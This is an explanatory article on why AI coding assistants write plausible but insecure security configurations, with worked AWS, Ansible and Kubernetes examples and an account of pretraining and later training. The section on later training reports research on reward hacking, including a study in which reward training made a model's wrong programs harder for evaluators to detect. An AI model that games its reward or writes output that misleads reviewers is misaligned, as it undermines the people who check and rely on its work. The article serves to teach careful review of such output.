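# Why AI coding assistants produce plausible but incorrect code, and how to review the security configurations they generate

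## Security configurations and what makes one correct

AI coding assistants are tools, built on language models, that write or edit code and configuration from instructions in ordinary language. Some, such as GitHub Copilot, work inside a programmer's editor. General chatbots such as ChatGPT can also write code and configuration files on request. In a 2025 survey by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to (cited in Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026, *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*).

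These assistants also write security configurations, the files and settings that decide who or what may reach a system, with which rights and under which protections. A generated configuration can read well, deploy without an error message and let the right people in, but also let in people its owner meant to keep out. Nothing visibly breaks, so the mistake can stay in place for a long time.

### The main kinds of security configuration

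A cloud permission policy lists which actions a person or program may perform, and on which resources. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, write these policies in JSON, a text format of nested names and values.

Firewall rules control which network traffic may pass. On AWS, a virtual server's firewall is a security group. According to AWS's *Security group rules*, each rule in the group consists of a protocol, a range of ports (numbered entry points on a machine) and a source or destination.

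Storage settings control who can read, change or delete stored files, and under what conditions. For example, AWS describes a policy that denies any request to a bucket (its name for a container of stored files) made over an unencrypted connection.

Kubernetes runs programs across many machines in pods, which are small groups of containers. Its configuration files, called manifests, describe what should run and how. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes a type of manifest that controls which pods may exchange traffic with each other.

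The database system PostgreSQL can restrict which rows of a table each user's queries may return or alter. In one example from PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a two-line rule lets each account manager see only the accounts that carry that manager's name.

### Infrastructure as code

Engineers can set all of these by hand, usually through a provider's web console. Increasingly, they use infrastructure as code instead. They describe the servers, storage, networks and permissions they want in files, and a tool such as Terraform compares the files with what already exists and sends the provider the commands needed to make the two match. This is faster than manual work and easier to repeat, and it suits coding assistants well because the whole job becomes writing text.

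No step in that process compares the file with what its author meant, so if the file mistakenly opens a database to the internet, the tool does so too. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) contrasts this with a latent defect in code, since the resulting storage bucket or security group is "exposed exactly as written". A bug in an application may do no harm until some unusual input reaches it, whereas an overly broad firewall rule takes effect on deployment. If an engineer notices the rule and narrows it in the console without changing the file, the next Terraform run will usually widen it again.

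### Allow, deny and least privilege

Suppose a reporting program has to read and write invoices in a storage bucket, and must have no access to the payroll folder in the same bucket. An assistant might write this policy for it:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:*Object",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
    },
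    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/payroll/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

Line by line, it works as follows.

- `Version` gives the edition of the policy language. It has nothing to do with the age of the file.
- `"Effect": "Allow"` makes the first statement a grant.
- `"Action": "s3:*Object"` sets out what the grant covers. S3 is AWS's storage service, and the asterisk is a wildcard, which matches any run of characters. The line therefore covers `GetObject` (read) and `PutObject` (write), along with every other S3 action whose name ends in "Object".
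- `"Resource"` limits the grant to the contents of one bucket. The wildcard at the end takes in every file there, payroll included.
- `"Effect": "Deny"` makes the second statement a prohibition. It covers all S3 actions (`s3:*`) on anything in the payroll folder.

Both statements cover payroll, so the Deny statement prevails there. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* explains that a Deny statement overrides an Allow statement whenever both apply to a request, even if someone adds the Allow later in a separate policy. AWS also refuses requests that neither statement covers, such as one to start a new server, because no policy allows them. It calls this an implicit deny.

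The policy still lets the program delete every invoice outside the payroll folder, which nobody asked for, because `DeleteObject` is one of the actions ending in "Object". This mistake is easy to make. AWS's *Amazon S3* uses the same wildcard in an example policy for "Read and Write access" and notes that it includes deletion, but anyone who copies the policy without the note will probably miss that.

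The policy violates the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that security engineers still draw on, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". AWS gives the example of a server that needs configuration data from a bucket and should get only read access to that bucket. Replacing the wildcard with `s3:GetObject` and `s3:PutObject` fixes the invoice program's policy. The program could still overwrite an invoice, so whoever wrote the requirement has to decide whether "write" was meant to include that.

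Default denial is not universal. AWS (2025) applies it to permission policies, but other systems start from other positions:

| Configuration | What happens when no rule applies |
|---|---|
| AWS permission policies | AWS refuses the request, unless it comes from the account's root user |
| AWS security groups | AWS blocks the traffic, but a new group starts with a rule that allows everything outbound |
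| Kubernetes network policies | Kubernetes allows all traffic to and from the pod |
| PostgreSQL row rules | With row security off, anyone with rights to the table reaches every row; with it on, ordinary users reach none |

Leaving out a rule can therefore either block needed access or leave access open. If an engineer forgets an Allow statement in an AWS policy, something breaks and a colleague reports it. But forgetting a network policy in Kubernetes breaks nothing, and the pod stays open to every other pod.

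A single file does not always determine what a system permits. For most AWS resources, an Allow in either the program's own policy or the resource's policy is enough, so a bucket policy stored elsewhere could give the invoice program rights that its own policy leaves out. When a server belongs to several security groups, AWS combines their rules. Kubernetes network policies also combine, so if one allows all incoming traffic to a pod, no other network policy can block any of that traffic.

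### Five questions to ask of a configuration

A reviewer can put five questions to any configuration, each harder to answer than the one before. A small firewall rule shows how they differ. Suppose the requirement is that engineers on the office network, whose addresses run from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255, can log in to a server over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. An assistant writes this rule for Ansible, another infrastructure-as-code tool:

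```yaml
- proto: tcp
  ports: [22]
  cidr_ip: 0.0.0.0/0
```

1. Does the file parse? Yes. The punctuation and indentation follow the rules of YAML, the format in which Ansible files are written. A missing bracket would have stopped it here.
2. Do its settings exist? Yes. Ansible recognises all three names. An invented one, say `allowed_network`, would have produced an error.
3. Will it deploy? Yes. AWS accepts the rule. It would have rejected one that named a nonexistent security group as the source, however well formed the file.
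4. Does the intended use work? Yes. An engineer in the office opens a connection on port 22, the usual port for SSH, and logs in.
5. Does the configuration refuse everything else? No. The source `0.0.0.0/0` means every address in IPv4, the older and still common internet addressing scheme.

The office has 256 of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) IPv4 addresses. An outsider who reaches port 22 still needs a valid key or password, but the rule removes one of the barriers that the requirement called for. Changing the last line to `203.0.113.0/24` fixes this, because that range covers exactly the office addresses. AWS's *Security group rules for different use cases* likewise gives the address range of the user's own computer or network as the source for SSH. People make this mistake too. AWS's *Limit access using Security Groups* warns that developers often open a group for testing and forget to close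 it before production.

The value `0.0.0.0/0` can be correct. In AWS's example of a public website, the load balancer, which distributes visitors' requests among the web servers, accepts web traffic from `0.0.0.0/0` because anyone may visit. To tell whether a rule is right, a reader needs to know the requirement as well as the rule.

Other configurations fail on the last question in ways that are harder to see. A Kubernetes network policy can admit pods that carry a certain label *and* belong to a certain namespace (a named subdivision of the system). With one extra dash before the second condition, the policy admits pods that meet *either* condition. Both versions are valid, and both admit the pods the writer intended. In PostgreSQL, a file can define a row rule but omit the separate command that turns on row security. The database then ignores the rule, and every user with rights to the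 table sees every row. Even an error-free Kubernetes network policy has no effect if the installation's network software does not support such policies, although Kubernetes still accepts the manifest.

Programs called validators can answer the first two questions in seconds, and a trial deployment answers the third. To answer the fourth, someone tries the action the configuration is meant to allow. No single test can show that the configuration refuses everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder described the prevention of all unauthorised use as "a negative kind of requirement", hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. They also explained that errors permitting unauthorised use last because normal use does not include attempts at improper access, and so does not reveal them.

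Their remedy was to base access on permission rather than exclusion, with refusal as the default. A mistake in such a system tends to refuse something legitimate, and users soon report it. The argument holds when someone forgets to write a rule, but the default gives much less protection against a rule that grants too much, such as the SSH rule. Security groups refuse all inbound traffic by default, and a single over-wide line overrode that default for port 22.

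### Plausible and correct

A configuration is plausible if it looks correct enough to pass a quick reading or whatever checks someone ran. It is correct if it meets its requirement, which for access rules includes refusing everything the requirement does not allow.

The second definition can be stated precisely. Let *R* be the set of requests that the requirement permits and *C* the set that the deployed configuration permits. The configuration is correct when *C* = *R*. A successful login from the office shows that one request in *R* is also in *C*, but the login would succeed even if *C* contained every possible request. Showing that *C* contains nothing outside *R* requires a separate check, which a useless configuration that refuses every request would pass. Some researchers use "correct" more narrowly. Shaw, for example, equates correctness in infrastructure as code with schema validity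 (roughly, the first two questions) and treats security separately, so the SSH rule would count as correct under that definition.

The terms "plausible" and "correct" come from research on automatic program repair, in which software tries to fix bugs without human help. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) calls a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect. Qi and colleagues checked whether patches reported by earlier researchers were correct. One repair system, GenProg, had been reported to fix 55 of 105 defects, but they found a correct patch for only 2.

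Part of the gap came from weak tests. Some checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, which shows as little about correctness as the fact that a configuration deployed. But most of the patches that did produce the right outputs were also wrong. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, meaning the system made the failing test pass by removing the code involved. Some of the plausible patches from the systems under study introduced new security vulnerabilities. These systems searched through possible edits and did not use language models, so the figures don't measure the error rate of a modern assistant. They do show that most of the patches that pass a set of tests can still fail to fix the fault.

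Later work kept the distinction between plausible and correct patches. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) defines a correct patch as one that "fixes and only fixes the bug". Similarly, a correct access rule allows the intended access and refuses everything else. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) applies the distinction to patches from language models. It calls a patch plausible if it passes the test suite, and correct if manual inspection then shows that it is equivalent to the human developer's fix.

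A reviewer of a new configuration rarely has a known good answer to compare it with, so they have to compare it with the requirement, which may itself be bad. Firouzi and colleagues describe a request to ChatGPT for an Ansible file with a default administrator account, the password written into the file, and a service reachable from anywhere. ChatGPT supplied all of it without a warning. By the definition above, the file was correct, at least on those points, but it was also insecure. Comparing a file with its requirement shows only where the two differ, so to catch an unsafe requirement, the reviewer has to question the request itself.

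## How learning to predict code produces fluent errors

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text or code in a very large existing collection. The model scores well by matching what people have already written, and its score does not depend on whether a configuration meets anyone's requirements.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

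A model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K.

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, given all the tokens so far. After `ports: [` in a firewall rule for SSH, `22` might get a high probability and `banana` almost none. To write a file, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities together gives the model's probability for the whole text:

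p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

L(p̂) = E_{x∼p}[−log p̂(x)]

*p* is the distribution of the training text, *x* is a text drawn from it, and p̂(*x*) is the probability the model gives that text. E is the average over many such draws. With natural logarithms, a text adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1, about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01.

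This formula depends only on how often a text occurs and how probable the model makes it. It doesn't measure whether the code runs, does what its author wanted or is secure. A model can still learn a good deal about correctness indirectly, because much published code works. But where the common way of writing something differs from the safe way, minimising the loss leads the model to give the common way a higher probability.

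### An invented example: the source address for SSH

Suppose the training data contain 100 snippets of the SSH firewall rule from the previous section, identical except for the source address. (The numbers are invented.) Sixty of them use `0.0.0.0/0`, which opens the port to everyone. The other 40 each use a different address range, because each comes from a different organisation's network. For simplicity, assume each address range is a single token.

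Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to `0.0.0.0/0`. The other 40 ranges occur equally often, so the loss is lowest when they share the remainder equally, at (1 − *q*)/40 each. The average loss per snippet is then:

L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log((1 − q)/40)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/*q* = 0.4/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.6, and each of the other ranges gets 0.01. These are the frequencies in the data. The loss is then about 2.15. A more cautious model that gave `0.0.0.0/0` a probability of only 0.1 would have a loss of about 2.90, and further training would push that probability back towards 0.6.

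The model's output then depends on how the software picks tokens. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model writes `0.0.0.0/0` every time, even though that value appears in only 60% of the data. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the model writes `0.0.0.0/0` 60% of the time and some other organisation's range the rest of the time.

The office in the previous section needed `203.0.113.0/24`. That range is not in the data, so the fitted model gives it a probability of zero and cannot produce it under either rule. Every possible output is wrong for this office, but `0.0.0.0/0` is the one likely to go unnoticed, because it still lets the engineers log in.

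Some or all of the 60 authors may have had good reason to open the port, but the snippets don't record what each of them needed.

A real model uses all the earlier text, including the user's request, so it will probably repeat the office range if the request states it. Otherwise, the model can only rely on what other people wrote.

### Why error-free training data would not be enough

Kalai and colleagues argue that a pretrained model would produce errors even if every text in its training data were valid. Their main subject is hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. They compare writing a valid output with judging whether a given output is valid. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that writes can be turned into one that judges.

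1. Take the set of all plausible outputs, leaving out gibberish, and divide it into valid outputs *V* and errors *E*. Assume that the training distribution contains only valid outputs, so *p*(*V*) = 1. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to *E*.
2. Set up a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half the items come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random.
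3. Use the model as the judge. It accepts an item if it gives that item a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The share of items it misjudges is err_iiv.
4. Work out what each misjudgement implies when the model writes. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*| and will write it at least that often. If the judge rejects valid items, some of the valid text lies among the outputs to which the model gives low probabilities. A well-trained model gives those outputs, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid ones can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of it, so the rest must go to errors.

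The result, in the form that applies to a model writing without a prompt, is:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because valid items and errors each make up half of the test. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term is δ = |p̂(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|, where *A* is the set of outputs that the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. If both terms are negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of the test items will write errors at least 20% of the time.

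δ is a weak measure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by scaling all its probabilities above the threshold up or down.

The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible outputs. The version with prompts replaces |*V*|/|*E*| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. Many security settings are either on or off. If one value is right and the other wrong, that ratio is 1 and the bound gives no information, but Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

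The theorem also does not make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues call errors inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. They argue that many errors survive after that stage largely because scoring rules reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

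The bound matters most when valid and invalid outputs are hard to tell apart, and they are hardest to tell apart when no pattern connects them. Birthdays are the standard example, because nothing about a person's name reveals the date. Kalai and colleagues model such "arbitrary facts" as questions with one right answer each, chosen at random and independently of the others, with "I don't know" also counting as valid. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples *N*. With a probability of at least 99%:

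err ≥ sr − 2/min_c|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

min_c|*E_c*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. The term containing *N* is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.0002 for a trillion, so it is negligible only with a lot of data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

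Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed by counting the things that appear in it only once. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. Similarly, if a fifth of the facts in a model's training data appear only once, a calibrated model has to reserve about a fifth of its probability for claims outside that data, with no information about which of them are true.

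In the SSH example, 40 of the 100 snippets contain a range that appears once. By Turing's estimate, about 40% of any further snippets would contain a range missing from the data. The fitted model gave such ranges no probability at all, so it would predict new snippets badly. A model that predicted them well would keep about 0.4 for unfamiliar ranges and would sometimes write one that looks right but has nothing to do with the user's network. (A hundred examples are far too few for the formal bound to apply.)

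This result grew out of an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They considered a model that writes without a prompt, and showed that with a probability of at least 99%:

Hallucination rate ≥ MF − Miscalibration − 300|Facts|/|Possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

MF is the fraction of the *n* facts in the training data that appear exactly once. The proof assumes "regularity", which roughly means that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. The 2025 paper derives this bound as a special case of the Is-It-Valid argument and adds prompts and "I don't know" answers.

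The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps these results and cites follow-up experiments that largely agree with them. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), hallucination in simulations by Miao and Kearns varied with the amount of novelty in the training data, as the 2024 bound predicts.

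Both formulas subtract the miscalibration term, so a badly calibrated model could in principle hallucinate less. However, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that the miscalibration caused by privacy-protecting training increased hallucinations. It reused Miao and Kearns's set-up, a very simple model trained on invented data in which the researchers know every true fact. The result is consistent with the theorem, which sets a minimum hallucination rate but no maximum.

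Evidence from large models is mixed too. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching medical terms to a standard list of codes and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it. However, the study counted frequency in its own dataset, which may be a poor guide to frequency in the pretraining data.

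### From facts to code

Some parts of a configuration file, like people's birthdays, can't be worked out from a rule. For example, Ansible calls the source of a firewall rule `cidr_ip`, not `allowed_network`. Version numbers and the names of cloud actions are just as arbitrary. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) tested models on cloud APIs, the named operations through which programs control cloud services. All the models made errors, including calls to operations that do not exist, and they made many more on rarely used APIs than on common ones. Models that scored well on general coding tests still did badly on the rare APIs. These models are old now, but the theory predicts this pattern.

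Invented names are also among the easiest errors to catch, because a validator rejects them. The statistical argument therefore best explains the errors that matter least to a reviewer. The rule with `0.0.0.0/0` contains nothing rare or invented, and the validator accepts it.

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) extend the 2024 theory and show where it stops applying to code. They ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They prove, under Kalai and Vempala's basic assumptions, that the deciding factor is "innovation", the probability a model assigns to statements missing from its training data. A model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone will not prevent this.

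This result probably applies to the arbitrary details in a file, such as an address range that the model has to fill in. It doesn't carry over directly to whole files, because the theory assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. A new file that combines known settings according to known rules is far more likely to be valid than a random one. Nearly every file a coding assistant writes is new, if only because it contains the user's own names for things, yet many of these files work.

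A model can also make mistakes in the parts of a file that follow rules, but for a different reason. Arithmetic determines how many addresses `203.0.113.0/24` covers, and a documented rule determines whether a Deny statement overrides an Allow. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts like these wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to poor models, meaning models that cannot represent the rule or have not learned it well. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. One likely reason is that the model receives tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. The Is-It-Valid bound covers these errors too, since a poor model is also poor at judging whether an output is valid. However, they don't depend on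 how often a fact appeared in training, and a better model can remove them.

The assistant may have made the SSH error simply because nobody told it which addresses the office uses. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory. They define an error using only the prompt and the response, so their definition cannot cover an answer that is wrong because of something the user never mentioned.

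Missing local information can mislead people as well. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an article by the software security company Trail of Bits, describes a crash in Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting copied code. A user asked Anthropic's assistant Claude to fix it. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself), which can crash a program if the calls nest too deeply, and rewrote it. The engineer who had written the function found the explanation plausible at first, and the crash did disappear, but the tool now produced empty output and failed its unit tests. Claude's diagnosis was reasonable for recursive functions in general, but in this program the calls could never nest deeply. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the user's Mac treated as the same name.

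Sometimes the request contains the necessary information and the output still contradicts it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument for why this must happen, because one could check the output against the supplied text. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it happens because an association that was frequent in training can outweigh a condition stated in the prompt. One of their examples is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to get there too, but many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances are usually associated with walking.

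To test the idea, Hu and colleagues wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They asked eight model configurations 2,925 such questions. When the prompt contained only the description and the two names, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. Many of these errors occurred even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain them.

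The mathematics behind this account depends on the strong assumption that the prompt does not change the balance between the two competing associations, and the experiments did not involve code. But an SSH rule presents a similar conflict if the request specifies the office's IP address range and the training data mostly use `0.0.0.0/0`. A reviewer should check the address in the file even when the request specified it clearly.

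It is still unclear how much each of these causes contributes to the errors in real generated code. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), a study of hallucinations in generated code, found signs that larger models hallucinate less, but concluded that the combined effect of model design, size and training data needs more systematic study.

### The comparison with compilers

Trail of Bits rejects the comparison between coding assistants and compilers. Some developers draw it when they predict that people will soon stop reading code, much as most programmers stopped reading the assembly language that compilers produce. A compiler can rearrange the work when it translates a program into another language, but if the translated program does something different, the compiler has a bug. A coding assistant doesn't come with a guarantee that it will preserve meaning. Its instructions are usually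 in ordinary language, and a request to "fix the authentication bug" doesn't specify what counts as fixed or which protections must remain.

The difficulty remains even when the input is exact. In the article's test, three leading models were asked to translate into Python a C function that adds one to an integer, and all three wrote the obvious version. None mentioned that C integers have a maximum size and that C does not define what happens when a program exceeds it, whereas Python integers keep growing. The example is limited evidence, because the Python function gives the right answer wherever C defines one. The difference would matter if the rest of the program relied on what a particular compiler did beyond the limit, which cannot be determined from the function alone.

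Trail of Bits also emphasizes that a compiler is deterministic, whereas an assistant may give different code for the same request. For security, determinism matters less than preserving meaning. In the SSH example, an assistant that always chooses the most likely token is deterministic, but it opens the port to the whole internet every time.

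## What later training rewards: human approval and passed tests

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a request for a firewall rule, it might write the rule, or it might write three more requests. Developers therefore train it further before they release it as an assistant. In this later training the model writes outputs of its own, each output receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The quantity it tries to raise is the average reward:

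E_{y∼π(·|x)}[R(x, y)]

Here *x* is a request, *y* is an output, π(·|*x*) gives the model's probability for each possible output, and *R* is the reward. Unlike the pretraining loss, this quantity can depend on whether the code works, if the developers choose an *R* that measures it.

Preference training takes *R* from human judgement. It rewards outputs that people, or a model that predicts their ratings, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training on checkable rewards takes *R* from an automatic check, which for code is usually a set of unit tests. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Ratings and tests both usually favour working code, but wrong code can also earn a high rating or pass the tests.

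### How preference training works

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the usual procedure:

1. People evaluate a collection of model outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those evaluations.
3. The main model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards whatever scored well.

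Developers use a reward model because having people judge every output in step 3 would cost too much. The model also adds a second proxy between the training and what the developers want. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is really correct (*R*\*), the verdict of a person with limited time (*R*^human), and the automatic score that the training raises (*R*^train).

*R*^train and *R*\* would agree if raters never made mistakes and the reward model copied their judgments perfectly. But people miss subtle errors, and earlier studies cited by Wen and colleagues found that they tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. A reward model trained on their ratings learns the same errors. If training then raises *R*^train without raising *R*\*, researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces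 whatever raises the score.

Raters have many chances to make this kind of mistake with security configurations. A rater comparing two bucket policies may well prefer the one with neat formatting and a confident explanation, even if its wildcard `s3:*Object` permits deletion. To mark it down, the rater has to know which S3 actions end in "Object".

Preference training removes many errors, and Kalai and colleagues list it among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can also make a model less calibrated. They reproduce plots in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The previous section's lower bounds on errors therefore constrain a finished assistant less.

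### An experiment on misleading code

Wen and colleagues tested whether this training makes wrong outputs harder for people to detect. For the programming half of the study, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a code model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to imitate the reference solutions in APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. Then they trained it further with a reward and compared the model before and after this second stage. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the APPS tests for its problem.

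In this half, Wen and colleagues based the reward on their observations of how evaluators tested programs, because too few human evaluations of programs existed to train a model of human preferences. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simpler if more of the original model's programs passed it.

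This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63). Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from both versions on a sample of 250 problems, without knowing which had produced each one. The researchers had hired twenty students and kept the ten who did careful work in a training round. Each evaluator had ten minutes per program, could write and run tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

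| Measure | Before the reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rise of 18.3 percentage points in the second row covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so a change in the mix of problems cannot explain it. Overall approval rose by 14.3 points while correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more mistakes.

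The evaluators' reasons for their verdicts help explain why. Before the reward training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs often passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the training hadn't used those tests. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and they contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On one problem, an evaluator found the original model's mistake by reading its clearly structured code. The retrained model's program passed all three of the evaluator's tests but only 32.6% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.1% for the original model's program.

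Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for passing all the APPS tests, and had evaluators judge a subset of 160 problems. Correctness rose, and wrong programs misled evaluators far less than under the two-test reward. This is strong evidence that the weak reward caused the trouble and that more thorough tests can reduce it.

The other half of the study used learned reward models, so it bears more directly on preference training. Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. After training with a reward model based on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model trained on evaluations of the same kind of task, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Correctness again hardly changed, but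 the model argued for its wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence.

The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because the study used small models, far weaker than current assistants, and the programs solved puzzles rather than configuring networks. With ten programming evaluators, the increase in errors only just reached conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). A commercial developer would also be unwise to reward code for passing two easy tests. The comparison between two tests and all of them remains useful, because every developer has to decide how much of the requirement the tests should cover.

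### What rewards from tests improve, and what they leave out

Training on checkable rewards corrects a weakness of pretraining. Code that calls an invented function or crashes on ordinary input fails its tests and earns no reward, however common the pattern was in the training data, and a confident explanation doesn't raise the score. Because a computer runs the tests, developers can score far more outputs than people could read.

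However, the reward depends only on what the tests check. Suppose the SSH rule must still let engineers at the office, and nobody else, reach port 22. Before this training, the model writes `0.0.0.0/0` 60% of the time, the correct office range 30% of the time, and another organisation's range 10% of the time. The only test attempts a login from the office.

In the simplest version of the training, developers sample many outputs, discard those that fail and train the model to reproduce the rest. The open rule and the correct rule both pass, so their ratio stays at two to one:

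| Source address in the rule | Before training | After training on the login test | After adding a test from an outside address |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0.0.0.0/0` (everyone) | 60% | 67% | 0% |
| The office range | 30% | 33% | 100% |
| Another organisation's range | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The pass rate on the login test rises from 90% to 100%, but the share of correct rules rises by only about 3 points. The share of rules that open the port to everyone rises by about 7. Real training methods are more elaborate, but none can teach a model to prefer the correct rule if the reward scores it the same as the rule that opens the port to everyone.

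The last column shows the effect of a negative test, which attempts something the configuration should refuse and passes only if it is refused. The test works perfectly here because the model has only three possible outputs. A real model might also write `203.0.0.0/16`, which admits 65,536 addresses, including the office's 256. That rule would pass both tests if the outside address was not in that range.

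Ordinary test suites contain few negative tests of this kind, because programmers usually test what the software should do. The same gap let the old program-repair systems described earlier make a failing test pass by deleting the code involved. Deleting a restriction from an access policy can work the same way, because a program that previously got an "access denied" message now runs.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

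A test suite usually gives full credit if the code passes and none if it fails. Many evaluations of language models score answers the same way, and give nothing for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring helps plausible errors persist through later training.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, so it scores better than abstaining. The same is true at 3%, 0.3%, or any chance above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer, as long as answers are graded only as right or wrong and abstentions get no credit.

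A penalty for errors changes the result. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the 30% guess earns 0.3 − (0.7 × 3) = 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 on average, so abstaining is better. More generally, for a confidence *c* and a penalty *L*, the average score for answering is:

c − (1 − c)L

This is above zero only when *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which Kalai and colleagues call the threshold, *t*. An evaluator who wants answers only when confidence is above *t* should set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*).

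| Penalty for an error | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Average score for answering at 30% confidence | Average score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
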